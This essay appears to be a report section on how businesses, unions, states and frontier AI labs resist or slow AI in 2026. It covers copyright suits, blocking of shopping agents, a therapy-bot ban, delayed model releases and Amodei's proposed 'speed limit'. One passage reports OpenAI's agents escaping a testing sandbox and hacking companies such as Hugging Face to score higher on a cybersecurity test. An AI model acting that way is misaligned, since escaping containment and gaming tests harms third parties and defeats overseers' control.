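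On 4 August an appeals court lifted the ban. Comet runs on the shopper's computer, sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity and receives instructions about where to click. The judges held that the shopper, not Perplexity, was entering Amazon's system, because only the shopper's browser contacts Amazon. They wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In September the court refused to reinstate the ban.

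The ruling left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service, which can be just as effective. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that LinkedIn lost a similar argument against hiQ, a company that collected data from public profiles, but won on breach of contract, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. The evening before, it had started blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

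Amazon says an agent should identify itself and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food-delivery apps do with restaurants. It also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that anything a user shares goes into secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it. A shop with no revenue at stake could fairly make the same complaints as Amazon. But *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also objected to agents skipping the personalised parts of its pages, which is a commercial concern. Perplexity says Amazon mainly wants to keep showing people advertisements, which brought it about $56 billion in 2024.

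Amazon has also been less strict about its own agent. Its Buy for Me feature orders goods from other companies' websites, and in early 2026 some small shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking them. Amazon's position is closer to AT&T's rule against other companies' telephone equipment than to the copyright suits because, like AT&T, Amazon controls the connection and sells a competing service.

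### Customer data held by software companies

In May 2025 Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, changed Slack's rules to bar other companies from copying customers' messages in bulk or using them to train language models. This hurt firms such as Glean, which had kept its own index of Slack messages for a search tool that covers all the programs a business uses.

Salesforce said it was protecting customers' data, and the danger is real, since every extra copy of a company's private messages could be stolen. But the rule also applies to customers that trust Glean and want it to have their messages. If privacy were Salesforce's only concern, it would have let customers choose, so it probably also made the rule to help sell Slack's own AI search. Salesforce still let outside programs search Slack on request, so the rule made competing products worse without excluding them.

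### Therapists, actors and writers

In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. The state's branch of the National Association of Social Workers backed the law, and the American Psychological Association had already warned federal regulators about chatbots that posed as therapists. Both groups argue that a chatbot, unlike a therapist, has no licence that can be revoked if it harms a patient.

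The safety argument is strong for today's unregulated products, but it does not explain the whole Illinois law. A rule based only on safety would let a company sell a system that had passed trials, as drug regulators do with drugs. Illinois lets therapists use AI to cut their costs but reserves the work that patients pay for to licensed people, however well a machine performs it. This protects therapists' income, whether or not anyone intended it to. Because the law concerns services sold as therapy, it does little to stop people from describing their troubles to a general chatbot.

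Hollywood's unions bargained with employers instead. Actors struck for 118 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios need an actor's consent, and must pay, to create a digital copy. Actors would fear a studio reusing their faces forever even if the copies took no one's work. The contract did not ban wholly artificial performers but required studios to notify the union and bargain over them. Screenwriters, who also struck that year, won a rule that studios could not make them use AI.

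These disputes give different answers to the question of what would settle them:

| Dispute | Objection apart from competition | Income at risk | Would payment or a safeguard settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors and Anthropic | Copying from pirate sites | Book sales | Yes, for past copying |
| The Times and OpenAI | Unpaid copying | Subscriptions and advertising | Probably |
| Thomson Reuters and Ross | Copied headnotes | Westlaw subscriptions | No, it refused a licence |
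| Amazon and shopping agents | Security, undisclosed agents | Advertising | Unclear |
| Salesforce and Glean | Customers' privacy | Slack's own AI search | In part |
| Therapists and chatbots | Patients' safety | Fees | Not under the Illinois law |
| Actors and studios | Control of their own likeness | Wages | Largely |

### Who adopts AI

Most firms are in no position to resist AI and can only decide whether to use it. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran et al., 2024) analyses a 2018 US Census Bureau survey of 850,000 firms. Fewer than 6 per cent used any of five AI-related technologies, such as machine learning, but most very large firms used at least one.

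Bonney and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, used a newer Census survey that samples about 1.2 million businesses. The share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to 5.4 per cent in February 2024. In the same survey, it was 9.7 per cent in August 2025. Large firms used AI more than small ones, though the share did not rise steadily with size, and young firms used it more than old ones. When the researchers counted workers instead of firms, AI use was higher at both the youngest and the oldest firms than at those in between.

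The comparison by size overstates adoption by large companies, because a firm with 10,000 employees counts as a user if a single department has adopted AI. Still, these figures do not suggest that established firms as a group are holding out. Firms that did not use AI most often said that it did not apply to their business. Some of those managers may have underrated it, as Christensen would expect, but few companies outside software and media have a product that AI can replace outright. Use was highest in the information sector, at about 18 per cent in the earlier part of the period. That sector includes publishers and software companies, which are also the most active in court. Midjourney, an image-generation company that Disney and Universal have sued, argues in its defence that the studios use such tools themselves and "cannot have it both ways", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

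### Effects on the building of AI

Resistance has changed how people may use AI in particular trades, but there is little sign that it has slowed the developers. OpenAI kept releasing models while defending itself against the Times. If it loses and owes $750 for each of the 10.8 million works, the bill will be $8.1 billion, less than its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At the $3,000 a work that Anthropic paid, the bill would be about $32 billion, which would seriously hurt a company that already loses money. The judge could also reduce the number of works that count.

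Withholding data has had a modest effect at most. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined C4, a collection of web text that developers often use for training. Within about a year, website owners had closed about 28 per cent of its most important and actively maintained sources to AI developers, but only about 5 per cent of its total text. Developers' software can ignore these restrictions, and companies with enough money can buy licences. Having to pay therefore burdens small developers most. Ross did not survive a copyright lawsuit, whereas Anthropic settled one and continued operating, so copyright may reduce the number of companies building AI without slowing the largest ones.

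A court could do far more by ordering developers to destroy their models, as the New York Times requested in its original complaint. OpenAI would then have to train replacements without the disputed articles. No American court has ordered this for a leading language model, and the Justice Department's brief makes it less likely. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the department told the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability. Such an order would also bind only the companies in the case, and nobody could recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

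## Leading AI companies and governments that ask for a slower pace

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI developers asked for limits on what their own companies build, unlike the publishers, shops and therapists who have tried to limit other companies' AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business for AI to replace, so they lack the usual motive for shelving it. Their leaders say the models are becoming dangerous, while some critics say the companies want rules that would keep them ahead.

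### Models held back by their makers

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it released only a version less than a tenth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model.

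Anthropic trained the first version of its assistant, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. The company later wrote that it had preferred to use Claude for safety research and had not wanted to speed up the field. ChatGPT had been available for more than three months by the time Claude came out, so Anthropic had given up its head start without preventing the acceleration it wanted to avoid.

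The delays of 2026 followed a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents. On 21 July the company disclosed that the agents had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks.

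In August OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached what it calls "Critical" cyber capability. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing the release of one of its models because of cyber concerns.

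Astra came out in September, a few weeks late. According to Fortune (2026), only a small group, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, had full use of its hacking abilities at first. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

OpenAI kept using Astra internally, with restrictions. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), smaller training runs continued under stricter controls, while the largest planned run and many other tasks were still on hold in mid-August.

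Anthropic announced broader restrictions on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. It has also postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

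| Model | Stated reason | Delay | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news, spam, impersonation | Nine months, in stages | Yes |
| First Claude, 2022 | Safety research, not speeding up the field | About a year | Yes |
| OpenAI's Astra, 2026 | Hacking ability | A few weeks, with some abilities restricted after launch | Yes, but with some work paused |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, 2026 | Weak misuse classifiers | No end date | Yes, but not for capability research in the first 14 days |
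| Anthropic's next generation | Security and alignment | At least six weeks | Not yet trained |

For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security staff can still use it. The limit is unusual because it applies to the company's own researchers. It matters because Anthropic said in the autumn that AI was dramatically speeding up its research.

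### The calls for a slower pace

A developer loses customers to the others if it slows down alone, and gains if it carries on while they slow down. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which people who each follow their own interest all end up worse off.

On 28 July, employees of the leading companies issued a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the signers, who included senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if it ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company.

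On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next AI. Second, the Hugging Face break-in suggested what stronger agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

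Amodei wanted outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits agreed by companies and democratic governments, and an attempt to coordinate with China. He had thought the 2023 calls to pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thought even an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI behave as intended) could greatly reduce the risk.

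Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the call for a slower pace within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. One would expect these positions from their businesses, since Nvidia sells fewer chips if developers train less, while the other companies had more to gain from a common limit than from slowing down alone.

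*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, follows the call for a slower pace with an outline for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block training and release. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.

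Amodei still opposed a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that companies could build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on a limit to how far AI can surpass people, and to raise it as safety methods improve. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future.

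### Concern about danger or protection of a lead

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, rejects the companies' account of their motives. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was damaging start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Regulatory capture means that an industry turns the rules meant to control it to its own advantage. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing". Axios reports that Sacks repeated the charge against Amodei's November plan.

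Karpf (2026) wrote *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and points out that the company was already winning the race it wanted to slow. A lead is easier to keep if everyone slows down. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of the next. If both must wait 90 days before using a new model for research, the gap stays at three months, but if only the leader waits, the gap disappears. Amodei wrote in his September essay that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead".

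The two explanations predict different behaviour:

| | If the companies fear the danger | If they are protecting a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | They pay for safeguards and accept lost revenue | They make cheap gestures |
| Hiring | They move researchers from new models to safety | They keep their best researchers on new models |
| Rules | They support rules that could stop their own models | They support rules they already meet, which override stricter ones |
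| Rivals carry on | They slow down anyway, at least for a while | They speed up again |

OpenAI's spending is weak evidence that it was concerned about safety. The company wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring its models took about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitored. But a company would probably have tightened security after such an incident even if it cared only about lawsuits and its reputation. By September, when Altman discussed a joint pause with staff, OpenAI was also short of computing. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Training less would have freed chips for paying customers, though this cannot explain the July pause, which came before the shortage.

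Anthropic's delay could be expensive because it has to pay for the computing it has committed to buy, whether or not it is training a model. Investors did not seem worried, and the company's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement.

Anthropic's staff moves are better evidence. The company had already transferred dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and Constantin reports that more than 100 others are now moving, including several of its most senior capability leads. A company that cared only about staying ahead would be unlikely to reassign the people who keep it there. However, Anthropic could reverse the moves, and better safeguards would also let it resume selling new models. OpenAI has shifted resources to safety too, but its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September,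 still lists building an automated AI researcher as part of its first goal.

Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had shared with members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results, and the bill would override some state laws.

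Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress, and argued that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. The company promised to revise it. But Anthropic chose what to put in its first draft, and that draft looks much like what one would expect if Sacks's charge were true.

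The November essay is much harder to explain as regulatory capture. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and that he says obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would usually want the opposite on both points. Start-ups far from the frontier would be exempt, which addresses Sacks's complaint about them, although a challenger would become subject to the rules as it began to catch up. The speed limit could also hurt the leader most, because it would delay the leader's use of a private model to pull further ahead.

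Still, Amodei wrote the essay after the backlash against the draft, and supporting a law carries little risk for a company while Congress is unlikely to pass it. A company's behavior while its rivals carry on is a better test. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that a lone pause could make the world less safe if less careful developers continued. That argument may be correct, but it would also suit a company that did not want to fall behind.

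Since then both companies have slowed down a little on their own. OpenAI stopped training in July without waiting for its competitors. Anthropic postponed its next model although no incident had forced it to, and Amodei announced the delay a day after Google DeepMind credited a leap in Gemini's abilities to AI improving itself. But Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require. A worried company in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, accepting a delay of weeks on its own but a delay of months only if its competitors had to accept it too. If Anthropic drops its limits when a competitor overtakes it, the explanation that it wants a slower pace to protect its lead will look much stronger.

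Anthropic also asked for regulation before it had a lead to protect. Amodei argued for it before a US Senate committee in July 2023, when Anthropic was far behind OpenAI.

### Governments as both push and brake

Unlike a company, a government can stop every AI developer in its country at once. The US government has mostly encouraged them instead. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Supporters of deregulation usually say it is needed to keep up with foreign competitors, above all China. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump dismissed fears of AI as a hoax.

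The administration nevertheless began to apply some restraint that month. On 29 September, Trump and companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says it encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. According to Reuters, six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The White House has also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Some members of Congress have proposed an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and Democrats take control of both houses in January, so binding rules may become more likely.

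Rivalry with China limits how long an American delay can last. Amodei puts the leading US companies rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so one wait of 60 to 90 days would use up only part of the lead, but four would add up to between eight months and a year. In practice the lead would shrink by less than that, because researchers could keep working with older models, but Chinese developers would gain from any slowdown they did not have to follow. Amodei therefore combines the proposal with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which would slow Chinese developers too.

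The same rivalry has led to proposals against Chinese open-weight models. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in November that the Republican chairs of two House committees call these models a security risk and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, while building up American open models. This would slow the use of Chinese AI, speed up the use of American AI, and shield American developers from some of their cheapest competitors.

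Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Such a ban would be an obvious thing to request if the company wanted regulation mainly to keep out competitors. Anthropic does want a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's sales as well as American security.

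### Inventions a state can keep secret

Governments suppressed inventions long before they worried about AI. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep it secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it. Inventors can claim compensation if they comply, and can go to prison if they don't.

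At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 orders were in force, or about one for every 500 US patents in force. This count does not measure how many useful products the public has lost, since many of the inventions are probably military and the government may be using some of them itself.

Secrecy orders can also fail. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. After public protests, the government withdrew the order within months.

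The Act gives the government little power over AI, because a developer without a patent can still sell a model and keep its trained parameters secret. A secrecy order also does nothing to stop a foreign laboratory that finds the same method independently. Amodei's proposed law would give the authorities more power within the United States by allowing them to stop a company from training a model.
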